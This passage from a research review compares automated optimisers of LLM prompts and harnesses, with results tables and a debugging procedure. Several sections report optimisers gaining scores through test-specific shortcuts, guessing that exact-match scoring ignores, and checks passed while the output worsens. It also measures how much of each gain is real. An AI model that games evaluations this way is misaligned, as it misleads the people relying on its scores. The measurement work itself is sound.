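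3. Claude Code proposes one change aimed at the main group of failures.
4. A third agent reviews the proposal and blocks it if it leaks data, alters the scoring or changes something off limits.
5. Claude Code tests the new version and keeps it only if the validation score rises.

The search moves from prompts to settings or structure only when prompt edits have stopped helping, the failure analysis points to a structural cause, and the task's rules allow the change. It stops after ten rounds or 50 versions.

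To limit overfitting, Claude Code can read individual training questions but sees only total scores for the validation and test questions. Each attempt goes into a new file, and a log records why earlier ideas failed. The final version is the one with the best validation score. Some of these protections are rules for the agents, backed by the reviewer, rather than technical barriers.

On the HotpotQA pipeline with GPT-4.1 mini, the second agent found 17 wrong answers, 13 answers that were too wordy and 8 refusals. A rule to be brief raised the validation score from 39.2% to 65.7%, and a rule to always give an answer raised it to 70.3%. The second rule makes the model guess, which an exact-match score doesn't penalise. The agent then marked the remaining failures as structural, because the searches hadn't found the evidence. However, the version with the best validation score still had the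 original two searches.

### FAPO against GEPA

Kassianik and colleagues compared FAPO with GEPA on six tasks and three models, starting both from the same pipelines and prompts. The table gives average test scores over three trials, in percent, with the standard deviation for FAPO.

| Task | Model | Original | GEPA | FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 37.1 | 67.6 | 72.7 ± 3.2 |
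| HotpotQA | GPT-5.4 mini | 55.6 | 56.2 | 69.6 ± 1.5 |
| HotpotQA | Gemma 3 12B | 56.6 | 61.7 | 62.8 ± 0.2 |
| HoVer | GPT-4.1 mini | 43.9 | 59.7 | 84.4 ± 17.3 |
| HoVer | GPT-5.4 mini | 26.3 | 31.8 | 80.3 ± 9.6 |
| HoVer | Gemma 3 12B | 24.9 | 54.0 | 86.7 ± 5.6 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 mini | 25.7 | 54.8 | 93.7 ± 9.8 |
| IFBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 24.5 | 48.4 | 86.1 ± 10.8 |
| IFBench | Gemma 3 12B | 34.7 | 42.5 | 62.3 ± 28.8 |

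FAPO beat GEPA in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and its average lead across all 18 was 14.1 points. About four-fifths of that lead came from the six comparisons on HoVer and IFBench, where FAPO changed the pipeline's structure and won all six by an average of 33.8 points. In the other 12, where it changed only prompts, it won nine and led by about four points on average.

On HoVer, FAPO lengthened the pipeline from three searches to four or five, sent several queries at a time, and added a fallback search based on names. With GPT-5.4 mini, GEPA's prompts raised the score from 26.3% to 31.8%, while FAPO's longer pipeline raised it from the same starting point to 80.3%. On IFBench, FAPO added ordinary code that enforces the constraints on the finished answer. Code also marks the answers, so an added step could pass the marking while making the text worse, for example by adding a required word where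 it makes no sense.

In the HotpotQA rows, GEPA's gain varies widely by model. It gained 30.5 points with GPT-4.1 mini, the model in its best-known result, but 5.1 with Gemma and 0.7 with GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-4.1 mini started nearly 20 points lower, probably because it gave wordy answers, which a prompt can easily fix. But GPT-5.4 mini could improve too, since FAPO's prompts raised its score by 14 points.

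The comparison is uneven because GEPA could edit only the prompts. Running GEPA on the longer HoVer pipeline would be a fairer test and would separate the effect of the extra searches from that of the optimiser. The extra searches also mean more work per question. Three trials is a small sample, and the spreads are wide because some trials found a structural repair and others didn't. On AIME, the competition maths test, GEPA led with all three models, by 0.4 to 4.7 points, but Kassianik and colleagues treat that result as inconclusive.

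Their tests also revealed a fault in the settings. With the original prompts, GPT-5.4 mini did much worse than the older GPT-4.1 mini on both maths tests. Both models had a limit of 16,000 output tokens, but for GPT-5.4 mini the limit also covered its hidden reasoning. The newer model often gave very short or malformed final answers, and became competitive only with a higher limit and more reasoning effort. A developer who saw only the malformed answers might have rewritten the format instructions instead of changing these settings.

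### When only the prompts can change

*MULTILOOP* (Gottesman, Yona and colleagues, November 2026) tested the same question on research agents. Its system has an orchestrator that sends questions to subagents, which can search the web, read pages and PDF files, and run Python code. The agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash. For ten rounds, a coding agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro read the traces, edited the system and tested it again. In one setup it could edit everything, and in another only the prompts, including tool descriptions. The test was 890 hard research questions from DeepSearchQA, where an answer is correct only if it lists every correct item and nothing else.

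| Multi-agent system | Fully correct | Subagents per question | Subagent steps per question | Subagents that hit the 30-step limit | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 67.3% | 10.9 | 152 | 19% | $4.25 |
| Only prompts optimised | 64.6% | 7.7 | 158 | 46% | $5.25 |
| Whole harness optimised | 71.9% | 14.0 | 250 | 35% | $7.15 |

Prompt-only optimisation lowered the system's accuracy. The orchestrator started fewer subagents, and each worked longer, so nearly half reached the step limit, which the optimiser could not change. The step limit may not be the main cause of the drop, though, since 35% of subagents also reached it in the best system.

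Optimising the whole harness helped, but mostly through changes to text. The only structural change was a new tool for downloading files, which let subagents load a data table into Python when search snippets didn't contain the figures. The optimiser also added an instruction for the orchestrator to divide questions into parts, but it didn't change what the agents pass to each other. Poor delegation was about as common in training runs after optimisation as before, while wordy final answers and lost constraints became rarer. The improved system also did about 64% more subagent work per question, which Gottesman and colleagues say may explain part of the gain.

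Optimisation lowered the score of the single agent, which had the same tools but no subagents, from 68.7% to 65.5%. Gottesman and colleagues traced the loss to one edit, which cut every tool result to 30,000 characters. The training set had only ten questions, all chosen because none of the original systems could solve them, so it could not have shown that the cut broke questions the agent used to get right. An optimiser with access to the code can therefore introduce the kind of pipeline fault that developers hope it will find.

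### How much of a harness gain is real?

Early results from the harness optimisers that several groups built in 2026 suggested that structure matters more than wording. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 improve a coding agent that started with a single tool for running commands. The agent's success rate on 89 terminal tasks rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. They also added each part of the new harness to the original agent separately. Memory alone raised the score to 75.3%, tools to 73.0%, and middleware (code that intervenes between steps) to 71.9%, while the system prompt alone lowered it to 67.4%. The drop is small, and the prompt was written to work with the other parts, so the test probably understates its value.

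Lin and colleagues optimised and measured on the same 89 tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the same method on a revised set of these tasks, but kept separate tasks for the final test. The average score over three models was 63.2% both before and after optimisation. When agents couldn't see the tests that mark their work, they scored 72.3% by making five attempts and letting the model pick one, against 67.4% with a harness optimised for the same number of rounds.

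The method did much better on long games with unfamiliar rules. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only refine its play and 77.5 when it could also write its own tools, skills and notes. Wang and colleagues think this is because the games leave more room to improve and give detailed feedback. But the agent adapted its harness to each game, so the result doesn't show that one improved harness carries over to new tasks.

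Extra attempts are one way for a harness to raise its score without being better designed, and tricks specific to the test are another. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split each gain into three parts:

gain = O + T + G

T is what the original harness gains when given as much compute as the new one. O is what the new harness loses when the researchers disable its test-specific tricks. G is the rest of the gain, which is an upper bound on the general improvement. Across 21 combinations of optimiser, task and model with significant gains, O averaged 54% of the gain and T averaged 14%.

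In one test on multiple-choice maths questions, 21 of the 35 questions used for optimisation had an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. That option was always right, and three different optimisers found the pattern. One harness then correctly answered all 53 new questions with such an option, but only 22 of the 71 without one. Testing on new questions from the same source therefore didn't expose the shortcut. Results were better for repairing bugs in real software, where no overfitting was detected and most of the gains came with little extra compute.

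Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tried to prevent this by restricting the optimiser. They allowed fewer edits per version as the search went on, and a critic rejected edits that mentioned particular tasks or answers before they were scored. A version that used more tokens had to gain enough accuracy to justify them. They optimised on legal tasks and tested on three other collections of office work, where the original harness averaged 39.7. Four earlier optimisers averaged between 38.0 and 40.6, and the restricted one averaged 43.6. Its harness still used 55% more tokens than the original, so some of the gain may come from extra compute.

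### Deciding what to change

Some faults occur where the model calls a tool. *Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser built at Airbnb that groups failures by cause and tries to fix each group by changing the prompt, the code between the model and the tool, or both. The code may correct a malformed value before the tool runs, return a clear error so that the model can retry, or block a call until a required action has been taken. On a test of multi-step tool use, the optimiser raised the success rate on new cases by 14.2 percentage points, from a baseline of about 51%. Removing parts of the method one at a time suggested that most of its lead over other optimisers came from sorting the failures and limiting the code to these three forms.

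Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for choosing between wording, structure, tools and model. The procedure below combines FAPO's order with the replacement test for finding the faulty step.

1. Collect 20 to 30 failed runs and find the earliest wrong output in each. Read that step's input exactly as the model received it, since a shortened tool result may look complete in the tool's own log.
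2. Ask whether a careful person could have produced the right output from that input. If not, leave that step's wording alone and find out where the information went missing. An earlier query that missed an existing document may need better wording. A pipeline that ran out of searches needs another one, and a cut-off result needs a higher limit or a way to read the rest. A fact that only the user knows needs a question.
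3. If the input was sufficient, add one line that states the missing requirement, as in the headroom test. Rerun the failed questions several times, along with some that used to work. Clearer role prompts repaired only a few of ChatDev's failed projects, so a small gain here is a reason to look elsewhere before writing a longer prompt.
4. If the model obeys the line in most runs but not all, and a program can detect the misses, move the rule into code. For a tool call, this can be one of the three forms that Zhao and colleagues use. If the agent keeps choosing the wrong tool, rewrite the tool's description or the tool itself.
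5. If the step still fails with enough information, a clear instruction and room to finish, give the same saved inputs to a stronger model. If that works, compare the cost of switching with the cost of splitting the step into easier ones. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) explores the second route, giving a smaller model simpler tools and ready-made skills so that it doesn't have to plan everything itself.
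6. Compare the old and new versions on questions that played no part in the earlier steps, including some from a different source. If the new version makes more model calls, let the old one make extra attempts up to the same cost. Had Gottesman and colleagues' optimiser also tried its 30,000-character limit on questions the single agent already answered correctly, it would probably have caught the damage.
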